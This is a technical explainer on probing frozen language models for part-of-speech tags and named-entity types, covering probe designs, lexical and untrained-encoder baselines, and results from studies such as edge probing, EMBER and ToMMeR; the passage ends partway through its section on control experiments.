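# Probing Pretrained Language Models for Part-of-Speech and Named-Entity Information

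## Tags, model representations and what a probe does

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors hold. A researcher runs text through a trained network, collects the vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those vectors alone. In language research, the network is usually a language model, a program trained to predict words from the words around them. Researchers often probe for a word's part of speech (such as noun or verb) and a named entity's type (such as person, company or country).

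Probes recover part-of-speech and named-entity labels with high accuracy from models trained without such labels. For decades, language software got the labels from a separate program that ran first, and people often cite the probing results to explain why newer systems manage without them. A probe score doesn't establish that explanation, though it may well be right. The reasons lie in the details of the labels, the vectors and the probe.

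### Parts of speech and entity types

A part-of-speech (POS) tag is a label for a word's grammatical category in its sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define these categories by a word's endings and its grammatical relations to its neighbours, and only loosely by its meaning. An entity type is the category of a named thing, such as person, organisation or place. The sentence *Washington will back the bill* takes both kinds of label:

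| | Washington | will | back | the | bill | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal POS tag | PROPN | AUX | VERB | DET | NOUN | PUNCT |
| Penn Treebank tag | NNP | MD | VB | DT | NN | . |
| Entity type | GPE | – | – | – | – | – |

PROPN and NNP mean proper noun, and AUX and MD mark the helping verb. GPE stands for geo-political entity, meaning a country, city or state. The one in this example has a government that can support a bill.

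The labels of *back* and *Washington* depend on the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin list six Penn tags for *back*. It is an adjective in "a back seat", a noun in "in the back", a particle in "buy back debt" and an adverb in "back then", and it has separate verb tags for the base form and the present tense. In their examples, *Washington* can be a person, a team, a city or a state. Only 14 to 15% of word types (distinct words) take more than one tag in the two English corpora they tabulate, but these words are common and make up 55 to 67% of word tokens (the running words of the text).

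Named-entity recognition (NER) means finding where each name in a text begins and ends and assigning it a type. The standard method tags each word, using B for the first word of a name, I for each later word and O for any word outside a name. The B and I tags also specify the type, so *n* types require 2*n* + 1 tags. In entity labelling, the experimenter supplies the boundaries, leaving only the type to predict. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduce an "edge probing" format in *What do you learn from context?* that covers labels on words, spans and pairs of spans. They use entity labelling for names and warn that its scores are not comparable with those of systems that also find the spans.

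### The label sets

Studies of English mostly take their POS tags from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), who describe how it was built, list 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs. Studies usually count 45 tags, though Tenney and colleagues have 48 labels. The Penn tags distinguish verbs by base form, past tense, gerund, past participle and two present-tense forms, with a separate tag for modals such as *can*.

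Coarser tag sets exist for work across languages. In *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011) proposed twelve tags and merged all seven of those Penn verb tags into one. The current list, Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, has 17. Six are for open classes (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections), which keep gaining new words. Eight are for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, and three are for punctuation, symbols and anything left over. According to *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (2026), this set follows the eight parts of speech of traditional grammar but distinguishes more classes, on the assumption that every word in any language fits one of them.

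The 17 Universal Dependencies tags drop some of Penn's distinctions, but they also separate prepositions from subordinating conjunctions, which Penn tags alike as IN. The choice of tag set also affects accuracy. When Petrov and colleagues trained a tagger on the Penn Treebank, its accuracy was 96.7% with the 45 Penn tags and 97.7% after they mapped its output to their twelve tags.

Tenney and colleagues take their entity types from OntoNotes, a corpus with several layers of annotation. Its documentation, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, defines eleven types of name: people, nationalities and religious or political groups, facilities, organisations, geo-political entities, other locations, products, events, works of art, laws and languages. Seven more types cover values: dates, times, percentages, money, quantities, ordinals and cardinals. The word *first* therefore counts as an "entity", and an average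 over all 18 types mixes ambiguous names like *Washington* with cases where a percent sign nearly determines the type.

All of these labels come from human annotators, who are not always sure. The Penn annotators could give a word two tags when they could not decide. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy on English POS tagging at about 97%, and good taggers score about the same, whatever the algorithm. A probe that reaches 97% therefore has very little room to improve. Jurafsky and Martin also cite an estimate by the linguist Christopher Manning that a third to a half of one strong tagger's remaining errors come from mistakes or inconsistencies in the training data.

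Older systems ran a tagger first because the tags made the next job easier. Knowing that a word is a noun helps predict what can stand next to it and how it attaches to the rest of the sentence, and a rule about nouns also covers nouns that the rule's author never thought of. The earliest POS tagger was probably one built in 1958–59 as part of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. For the Penn Treebank, too, a tagger assigned tags, people corrected them, a parser produced rough trees from the result, and people corrected those. Question answering and information extraction systems used entity types in a similar way, for example to distinguish *Washington* the person from *Washington* the place. In 2011, Petrov and colleagues still called POS tagging a critical component of most language-processing systems.

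### How a model turns words into vectors

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. BERT and GPT (both from 2018) use subwords, so *pineapples* may be split into *pinea* and *pples*. The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table. This vector is context-free, so *back* has the same one in every sentence. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce only context-free vectors, one per word type. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) call this their main disadvantage in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, since many words have several meanings.

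A contextual model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT, each layer computes a new vector for every token by combining its vector from the layer below with those of other tokens. After a few layers, the vector at *back* depends on *will* and *the bill* as well as on *back*. A model's representation of a token at a given layer is the vector it computes for that token there. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

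The weights that do the combining are learned in pretraining, when the model is trained to predict words in a large amount of text without tags. GPT predicts each word from the words to its left. BERT predicts masked words from the words on both sides, and also predicts whether one sentence follows another. It was trained on 800 million words of fiction and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. ELMo, another 2018 model that appears often in this literature, has two layers of an older recurrent design and combines a left-to-right predictor with a right-to-left one.

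In GPT, later tokens can't affect a token's representation, so *Washington* at the start of a sentence has the same vector whether the next words are *will back the bill* or *was born into slavery*. A probe on that vector alone therefore can't distinguish the government from the man. In BERT, the two vectors can differ because a token's representation also depends on the words after it.

### A probing experiment

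The procedure goes like this.

1. Freeze the model. Its weights stay exactly as pretraining left them.
2. Run sentences with known tags through it and store the vector of each token at a chosen layer.
3. Align subwords with words. The treebank has one tag for *pineapples* and the model may have two vectors. Tenney and colleagues match the two versions of the text by edit distance, then merge the vectors within a word or name into a weighted sum, with weights that the probe learns.
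4. Train the probe to predict the tag from the vector, changing only the probe's own weights.
5. Test it on sentences that were not in its training data.

The simplest common probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector of one token, $A$ is a matrix with one row per tag, and $b$ holds one number per tag. Each row of $A$, multiplied with $h$ and added to its entry in $b$, yields a score for its tag. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ so that the correct tags get higher probabilities. With 45 tags and ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers the probe has 46,125 adjustable numbers, and Hewitt and Liang train it on 39,832 sentences.

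A toy version has three tags and vectors of two numbers. Suppose the vector for *back* in *Washington will back the bill* is $h = (1, 2)$, and training has produced the rows and offsets below.

| Tag | Row of A | b | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| VERB | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.82 |
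| ADV | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The probe predicts VERB. If the vector for *back* in *a small building in the back* is $(2, -1)$, the scores become 3, 0 and −2.5, and the probe predicts NOUN with probability 0.95. With context-free vectors, both occurrences would have the same $h$ and so get the same tag, and at least one prediction would be wrong.

A linear probe can separate tags only with linear boundaries. In the toy case, NOUN and VERB get equal scores along the line $h_1 = 3h_2 - 1$, and the probe predicts one tag on one side and the other tag on the other. Probes with a hidden layer can draw curved boundaries, but they can also learn more of the task themselves, so Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score reflects the representation or only what the probe has learned.

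### Scores and baselines

POS tagging is usually scored by accuracy, the number of correct tags divided by the number of tokens. For entities, accuracy would be misleadingly high, because most words belong to no name and a program that found nothing would still be right most of the time. Researchers therefore use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision ($P$) is the share of the system's labels that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the true labels that it found. If a system marks ten names as organisations, eight of them correctly, and the text has twelve organisations, then precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. In named-entity recognition the unit is the whole name, so a system that marks only *Jane* in *Jane Villanueva* as a person gets no credit. Tenney and colleagues report F1 for POS tags too, so that all their tasks share one measure.

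Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering this requires a baseline. The majority baseline gives every token the most frequent tag in the training data. It guards against overrating a score that is high only because one tag is very common, but with 45 tags it is easy to beat.

A far stronger baseline gives each word its own most frequent tag, so *the* is always a determiner and *back* gets the same tag in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin put this method's accuracy at about 92% for English, about five points below human accuracy, even though it ignores the rest of the sentence. Most of a probe's 97% accuracy could therefore come from word identity.

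Probing studies make this comparison with a lexical baseline, in which the same probe is trained on vectors that carry the word but not its context. Tenney and colleagues use the subword embeddings for BERT and GPT, and for ELMo the layer that builds a word's vector from its letters. The difference between the baseline score and the score on the full representations measures what context adds. This difference is more relevant than the raw score to whether a model has computed the tag of *this* occurrence of *back*.

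### Decodable, used, redundant

If a probe comfortably beats its lexical baseline, the tag is decodable, meaning that a probe of that kind can predict it from the representations. This does not show that the model uses the tag information, meaning that the information has a causal effect on the model's own predictions. Testing for use requires changing the representations and measuring the effect on the predictions. Neither decodability nor use shows that the tag is redundant, meaning that supplying it as extra input brings no gain on some task. Testing for redundancy requires running the same system with and without tags.

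A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately, after the model is finished. As Belinkov points out, the probe's score is calculated without regard to the task the model was built for. If every later weight in the model multiplied one coordinate of the vector by zero, a probe might still predict tags perfectly from that coordinate, even though erasing it would leave the model's output unchanged. A milder version of this happens in practice. Belinkov describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which they trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

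A model can also use information that a simple probe cannot decode. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, which have the same sign if the word is a noun and different signs if it is a verb. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. A later layer of the model is not restricted to straight lines, so it can compute the distinction and pass it on to the prediction. A more flexible probe would also find it. A claim that information is decodable therefore needs to specify the type of probe.

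Whether tags are redundant depends on the task as well as the model. Topic hardly depends on grammar, so POS tags might not help a system sort news articles by topic even if the model's vectors contained no POS information. A null result there would not show that the tags can be decoded from the vectors or that the model uses that information. Tags can also help when both are true. A probe with 97% accuracy still mislabels 3% of words, and those may be the words for which a correct tag would help most. The probe also had tens of thousands of tagged sentences to learn from. A system trained on a few hundred examples of another task may never learn to extract the same information from the vectors, so adding tags to its input could still help.

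## How accurately tags can be read from frozen models

Probing for parts of speech is older than BERT and GPT. Researchers first tried it on machine translation networks, in which an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors and a decoder produces the translation from them. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight, who in 2016 trained a logistic regression classifier on the vectors of two translation encoders to find out what syntactic information the vectors held.

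### Translation networks and early language models

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation networks on TED talks, froze the encoders, and fitted a classifier with one hidden layer to predict POS tags. With encoders that translated into English and built each word's vector from its letters, the classifier tagged hand-annotated Arabic text with 93.7% accuracy and German with 94.6%. Accuracy was 80.3% and 87.7% when the encoders instead learned one vector per whole word. Rare words account for much of the difference. In one Arabic system, the letter-based vectors were 14.3 points better overall and 37.6 points better on words missing from the training data. Arabic marks definite nouns with a prefix and many plurals with a suffix, so the spelling of an unfamiliar word often reveals its tag.

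The training task also affected how useful the vectors were for tagging. Arabic vectors were better for tagging when the network translated into English than when it translated the same sentences into German or Hebrew. Belinkov and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce Arabic sentences in Arabic. It copied them almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation networks, evidently because copying a sentence takes less grammatical information than translating it.

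A follow-up, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), reports that probes on translation encoders always beat the majority baseline, which is easy to beat for POS tags. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, used a stronger baseline that gives each word its own most frequent tag, which was right 88.0% of the time on their data. They probed recurrent networks trained for four different tasks. At their best layers, the translation network reached 92.7% and the language model 93.6%. The language model was trained on the text of a single annotated corpus, without the annotations, so learning to predict words from this fairly small amount of text was enough to remove almost half of the baseline's errors. A parser scored highest, at 99.9%, but its input already included the correct tags.

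### Edge probing

By 2019 there were several pretrained models to compare, and Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing to run the same probe on all of them for eight kinds of label. Each example consists of a label and one or two spans of text. The span is one word for a POS tag and the whole name for an entity type. A dependency, which is a grammatical link such as the one between a verb and its subject, has two spans, the word and the word it depends on.

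The probe first combines the vectors inside the span into one vector, then classifies the result. For a span from token $i$ up to, but not including, token $j$:

$$r = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} a_k\, W e_k, \qquad p = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(r))$$

Here $e_k$ is the frozen model's vector for token $k$, and $W$ is a matrix that the probe learns. The weights $a_k$ add up to one, and the probe computes them from the vectors so that it can give more weight to the informative tokens in a long name. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, here a small network with two layers. The function $\sigma$ turns each label's score into a number between 0 and 1, treating the labels separately because some of the eight tasks allow several at once. When there are two spans, the probe joins their vectors before classification.

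The sum includes only vectors from the span, so in *Washington will back the bill*, the probe for *Washington* receives no vector from the rest of the sentence. If it can distinguish the government from the man, the frozen model must already have carried information from the other words into the vector at *Washington*. A probe that received the whole sentence could have used the other words' vectors to make the distinction.

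Besides ELMo, GPT and BERT, Tenney and colleagues tested CoVe, the encoder of an English–German translation network trained on 7 million sentences. CoVe's vectors also include each word's context-free GloVe vector. For ELMo, GPT and BERT, the probe can use a mixture of all layers, whose weights it learns for each task. For GPT and BERT, they also tried joining the top layer to the subword embeddings, which scored 1 to 3 points lower on average. The table below gives F1 on the test set with the mixture.

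| Model | POS, lexical baseline | POS, full model | Errors removed | Entity type, lexical baseline | Entity type, full model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 85.7 | 94.0 | 58% | 88.4 | 90.3 | 16% |
| ELMo | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% |
| GPT | 88.2 | 95.0 | 58% | 88.6 | 92.5 | 34% |
| BERT-base | 88.4 | 96.7 | 72% | 90.9 | 96.2 | 58% |
| BERT-large | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |

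The three best POS scores are practically tied, since the margin of error on each is up to half a point. BERT-base reached 97.0 with the other way of combining layers. These scores are about the same as human accuracy. On entity types, GPT scores clearly lower than ELMo and BERT. This is probably partly because its vectors cannot contain information from later words, but GPT also differs from the other two in its training data and design.

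### Why the gains look small

BERT-large gains 8.8 points over its lexical baseline on POS tags and 4.7 on entity types. These gains look modest beside the scores themselves, because the word alone already gives most of the answers. Context can't improve on a prediction that is already right, so it is more informative to ask how many of the baseline's mistakes disappear:

$$\text{errors removed} = \frac{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{lexical}}}{100 - F_{\text{lexical}}}$$

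The full representations remove 8.8 of the lexical baseline's 11.9 points of F1 error on POS tags, or about 74%, and 4.7 of its 8.2 points on entity types, or about 57%. If we treat F1 as accuracy, which is close enough here, the baseline gets about 12 POS tags wrong in a 100-word text, and the full representations correct about 9 of them. Tenney and colleagues make the same calculation for ELMo and conclude that it encodes information about the type of the particular word or name.

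Pretraining doesn't account for all of this improvement. Some of it also appears when the model's weights are random, or when the probe is simply given the neighbouring words.

The same calculation changes how tags compare with other kinds of label. These are the BERT-large scores for six of the tasks:

| Task | Spans supplied | Lexical baseline | Full model | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
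| POS tag | a word | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Entity type | a name | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 | 57% |
| Phrase type | a phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependency label | a word and its head | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Core semantic role | a verb and its argument | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 | 77% |
| Relation between two things | two mentions | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

Context seems to help twice as much with phrase types and core semantic roles (such as the pusher or the pushed in *Mary pushed John*) as with POS tags, if judged by raw gain. If judged by errors removed, it helps as much with POS tags as with dependencies and core roles, and as much with entity types as with phrase types. The main thing that distinguishes the two kinds of tag is how much a system can guess from the word.

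Full-model scores are somewhat lower for dependencies than for POS tags, and the same is true of other models. Starace and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, and XLM-R, its counterpart for 100 languages. Across English, Italian and Greek, accuracy was 95.5% to 97.9% for POS tags and 90.9% to 94.8% for dependency labels.

The probes behind these dependency scores were given the two linked words, which is easier than having to work out which words are linked. Blevins and colleagues gave a probe pairs of words, half of them linked, and had it classify each pair as linked or not. The probe reached 80% accuracy on the best layer of their language model, but only 50%, the same as guessing, on GloVe vectors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues reconstructed whole dependency trees from the vectors of BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter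 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell as the linked words moved further apart and as the sentence structure became more deeply nested. In simple test sentences, putting the verb three words after its subject lowered the score by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A POS tag belongs to one word, so a POS probe doesn't have to find a linked word elsewhere in the sentence.

### Linear probes on single layers

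Edge probing gives the probe two hidden layers and a mixture of the model's layers. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, gave it much less to work with. Their probe is linear and uses the vector of a single token from a single layer. For names, it must do full recognition on CoNLL-2003, a standard set of news stories, so it has to find the boundaries as well as the types. They report the best layer of each model:

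| Vectors | POS, Penn Treebank | POS, web text | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (context-free) | 90.5 | 83.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT | 93.8 | 91.3 | 58.1 |
| ELMo | 97.3 | 95.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT-large | 96.7 | 95.8 | 84.4 |
| Best earlier system without pretraining | 98.0 | 95.8 | 91.4 |

For POS tags, a linear probe on frozen vectors comes within about a point of systems built and tuned for tagging, and it equals them on web text. This is stronger evidence than the edge-probing result because a linear probe can do so little on its own. Context also matters more on web text, where GloVe does badly. BERT-large removes about 74% of GloVe's errors there, compared with 66% on the Penn Treebank.

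Results are weaker for named-entity recognition (NER), where BERT-large is 7 points behind the older systems and GPT barely improves on GloVe. GPT processes text from left to right, and its training text was all in lower case, which removes capitalization, one of the best clues to an English name. Liu and colleagues concluded from the NER results and similar ones on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing) that pretrained models did not capture much transferable information about entities.

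The 96.5 for entity types in edge probing need not contradict that conclusion, because the two studies tested different tasks. Edge probing supplies the boundaries, so the probe does not have to determine whether *Washington* is a name, or whether a longer name ends at *York* or at *Festival*. Liu and colleagues' probe had to determine this for each word separately, using a linear classifier on a single vector. When they replaced it with a much larger probe, which had two recurrent layers of its own and could combine information across the sentence, NER on ELMo's vectors rose from 82.9 to 90.1. The vectors therefore held more information about names than the linear probe could extract, although a probe that large also learns much of the task itself. The corpora also differ, so the gap between 96.5 and 84.4 does not measure how hard it is to find boundaries.

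Researchers still use the edge-probing tasks. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) runs an extended version of the suite, which it describes as a tool for analysing representations more than for finding practical solutions to the tasks.

### Finding the names as well as typing them

*Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) presents EMBER, a practical method for labeling names while a language model is writing, without changing the model or running a second one. It works on decoder-only models, the left-to-right design used by GPT and most current chatbots. Because the paper tests full recognition and reports results for finding and classifying names separately, it also gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost in identifying where names begin and end.

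EMBER uses two probes, each with one hidden layer.

1. The type probe takes a token's vector at one layer and predicts a B, I or O tag with an entity type.
2. The span probe predicts where names begin and end. Its input is not the vectors but the attention weights, which are the numbers that determine how much each token's new vector draws on each earlier token. A model computes many sets of these in parallel. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 25 sets ("heads") per layer, there are 1,200 weights for every pair of tokens. The probe looks at the weights between the first token of a possible name and the token just after its end.
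3. A final step combines the two. When the type probe marks a token as part of a name and the span probe finds a name ending there, every token in that name gets the type of the last one.

The last step is included because the model processes text from left to right. In *New York Film Festival*, the vectors at *New York* can only reflect a place, but the vector at *Festival* depends on all four words and can indicate an event. On the development data, labelling each token by itself gave GPT-2 XL an F1 of only 71.1 on CoNLL-2003 and 64.4 on OntoNotes. Using the spans raised these scores to 90.5 and 79.4.

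With EMBER, GPT-2 XL scored 85.1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set and 79.3 on the OntoNotes test set. The best fine-tuned systems that Popovič and Färber cite, in which all of a model's weights were trained for this task, scored 94.6 and 91.9, which is 9.5 and 12.6 points higher. Most of EMBER's errors are missed names. On OntoNotes, 88% of the names it marks are right, but it finds only 72% of the names in the text.

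When Popovič and Färber supplied the correct boundaries, the type probe alone scored 95.5 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.7 on OntoNotes, and the best of their seven models reached 96.4 and 93.5. These scores are close to the edge-probing figures, even though the models read from left to right. So the main difficulty is finding the names, and an entity-labelling score is weak evidence of how well a probe can do that.

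Typing isn't always easy either. On medical abstracts that mention drugs and diseases, typing reached 98.9 with the boundaries given, and the whole system reached 75.1. On a collection of new and unusual names from social media, typing reached only 61.1 and the whole system 35.4. That collection is hard even for a specialised system, which scored 60.5, but the lower typing score shows that the high figures depend on names that are familiar or have an obvious type.

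High scores depend on having many labelled examples. Popovič and Färber compared new vectors with a few stored examples instead of training a probe. With five examples per type, GPT-2 XL scored 39.6 on CoNLL-2003, the same score other researchers got by putting five examples in its prompt. With 100 examples, it scored 57.7.

Some errors come from word order. In *Harry Potter is a book title*, EMBER labels the name as a person because the words that would correct this come later. In *The book is titled Harry Potter*, it correctly labels the name as a work of art. *Just Pass Twice* (Ewais, Hashish and Ali, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model the text twice in a row. Every token in the second copy comes after a full copy of the sentence, so its vector can reflect the words on both sides. The system beat the previous best by an average of 7.9 points in tests on entity types for which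 it had no training examples. It also represents each entity type by a definition, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Newer models

EMBER does not improve much with newer or larger models. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, released in 2024, it scored 86.0 on CoNLL-2003 and 79.1 on OntoNotes, almost the same as with GPT-2 XL. In the Pythia family, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did no better than the 2.8-billion one. Both have the same number of attention heads, which Popovič and Färber found predicted the results better than overall size did. This might be expected, since the span probe works from attention weights.

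Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, concentrated on the bottleneck. Their probe only finds mentions of entities and leaves out the types. It has fewer than 300,000 adjustable numbers, and it reads vectors from an early layer of a frozen model. For each pair of tokens it computes a matching score,

$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two vectors and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are small matrices that the probe learns. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions after this transformation. A simple logistic model then combines the matching scores within a candidate span with a separate score for its last token and one for the token after it, and returns the probability that the span is a mention. The training labels came from GPT-3.5, so the probe learned that model's idea of an entity.

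The probe found 93% of the labelled names across 13 datasets it had not been trained on. Only 23% of the spans it marked were in the official labels, but those labels cover a limited list of types, so a correctly marked *philosopher* would count as a mistake. Morand and colleagues had another language model judge the extra spans, corrected its judgments with human checks, and estimated the true precision at about 89%. The judging model used a broad definition of an entity, and the human annotators agreed with it less often on biomedical text. The 93% is also an overall figure, dominated by the large datasets. The probe found 73% of the names in OntoNotes and 42% in a dataset that counts pronouns as mentions.

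For full recognition, Morand and colleagues trained the probe further on each collection and added a small classifier for entity types. The scores below are F1, and GLiNER is a fine-tuned system they used for comparison.

| System | Frozen model | Weights trained | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | GPT-2 XL | 11.5 million | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| ToMMeR with types | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7.7 million | 86.8 | 81.7 |
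| ToMMeR with types | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.9 million | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| ToMMeR with types | RoBERTa-base | 7.4 million | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| GLiNER | none (fine-tuned) | 209 million | 88.7 | 89.0 |

The best frozen model here is RoBERTa-base, which dates from 2019 and is a small fraction of the size of the Llama models. It can use context on both sides of a name, but this is unlikely to be the only reason it does best, because BERT-base, a similar encoder, is not consistently ahead of Llama. These results give no evidence that names are much easier to read from the vectors of bigger language models.

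The entity types in these experiments are mostly broad, with only 4 in CoNLL-2003 and 18 in OntoNotes. In *NER Retriever*, Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) looked for finer types, such as politician or mountain. Without training anything, they measured how similar the vectors for two names were, and tested how well this similarity separated same-type pairs from different-type pairs. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a same-type pair is more similar than a different-type pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The best vectors from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78, and the best from each of three other models scored between 0.56 and 0.74. Llama's score may be slightly too high because it is the best of the 416 kinds of vector they tried from that model.

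An AUC of 0.78 means that fine types are one of many things that affect the similarity between vectors. Shachar and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 400 types to make type information more prominent. They used it to search for texts that mention types outside the training set, with a separate system to find the names. It clearly beat ordinary keyword search on two of three collections, scoring 0.34 against 0.22 and 0.32 against 0.08, where 1 would mean that every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one. On the third, the two methods were about equal. Supplying the correct name boundaries raised the network's three scores by 0.03 to 0.06.

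According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), classifying the relation between two entities from a model's internal vectors remains harder than recognising the entities. For POS tags, *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trains linear probes on a large language model for just three classes, nouns, verbs and adjectives. It focuses on how further training changes the probes' accuracy, and finds a general rise in the later layers.

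### Languages with little data

Nearly all of these scores are for English or for other languages with plenty of text online. On Wikipedia text, with Llama 3.2 as the frozen model, ToMMeR found 85% of the labelled names in Spanish, 87% in French and 91% in German, but only 41% in Chinese. It had learned from English annotations, and Llama's training was also mostly in English.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven multilingual models for POS tags and named entities in six African languages, using a probe with a single hidden layer of 50 units. They report quite high raw POS accuracies, but base their POS conclusions on selectivity, which is the accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. For NER, they base their conclusions on the gain in F1 over the same network with random weights, because it is not obvious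 how to design a control task for names of several words.

The clearest comparison is between XLM-R-large and AfroXLMR-large, which is XLM-R-large with additional training on 17 African languages. The table gives the best layer for each model, along with the number of tokens in mC4, a web corpus, as a rough guide to how much text exists in each language.

| Language | Tokens in mC4 | POS selectivity, XLM-R | POS selectivity, AfroXLMR | NER gain, XLM-R | NER gain, AfroXLMR |
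|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1 billion | 19.1 | 21.8 | 80.0 | 78.4 |
| Hausa | 200 million | 14.5 | 16.6 | 66.6 | 70.6 |
| Igbo | 90 million | 3.3 | 7.6 | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| isiXhosa | 60 million | 38.2 | 42.5 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| Luganda | none | 20.0 | 27.0 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
| Naija Pidgin | none | 19.6 | 22.0 | 74.2 | 76.3 |

F1 can't be negative, so the pretrained model's own NER score must be at least as large as its gain. Probes on AfroXLMR-large must therefore have reached an F1 of at least 70 in every language except Igbo, and they had to find the entity boundaries themselves. These scores are respectable compared with EMBER's results in English, although the data and label sets are different.

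The additional training improved eleven of the twelve figures. One of the larger improvements was in Luganda, which was not among the 17 languages. Luganda is a Bantu language, like Swahili and isiXhosa, and Bantu languages make up a good part of the African text in both models' training data. Igbo, by contrast, belongs to the Volta-Niger family, which was absent from XLM-R's training data and made up little of AfroXLMR's. A smaller model, AfriBERTa, was trained on Igbo text, yet its best POS selectivity for the language was slightly below zero. Aduah and Meyer conclude that related languages can help, but that a model generally needs text in the language itself.

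The table is less suited to comparing languages. IsiXhosa has by far the highest selectivity, but it builds long words out of many parts, so its test data probably contains more word forms that were absent from training. A probe can't have memorised random labels for those forms, which lowers the control score and raises the selectivity, regardless of what the model has learned about isiXhosa grammar.

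## How control experiments separate the model from the probe

A probe could tag 97% of words correctly even if pretraining had taught the model nothing about parts of speech. The probe trains on tens of thousands of tagged sentences, and if the words can still be identified from the model's vectors, it can learn the tags from those examples as any tagger would. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if a representation loses no information about the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The raw text also meets this condition, so it would count as encoding parts of speech if probe accuracy were the only test.

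The lexical baseline measures how well the tag can be predicted from the word alone. Any gain above it may come from pretraining, but the probe may also have learned which neighbouring words go with which tags, since a network's architecture carries information about those words into each vector whatever its weights are. Researchers try to separate these explanations by rerunning the probe on an untrained model, on only the nearest words, or with random labels.

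### Untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared several encoders with the same recurrent design as ELMo. Most were trained on millions of sentences, for example to predict words, translate or copy their input. One was untrained, with random weights and word vectors. They trained a probe with 1,000 hidden units on each encoder to predict Penn Treebank tags, then repeated this with only 10% and 1% of the tagged sentences. The table gives accuracy for the untrained encoder's first recurrent layer and for the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

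| Tagged sentences used | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained encoder | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained encoder beats the most-frequent-tag baseline by 3.8 points, more than half of the trained model's 7.0-point gain. This is possible because random weights don't necessarily destroy information. Every word has its own random vector, and the recurrent layer always mixes it with its neighbours' vectors in the same way, so *back* gets a consistently different vector after *the* than after *will*. With enough examples, a probe can learn which mixtures go with which tags. Engineers have long used this approach deliberately in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network fixed and train only the classifier that reads it.

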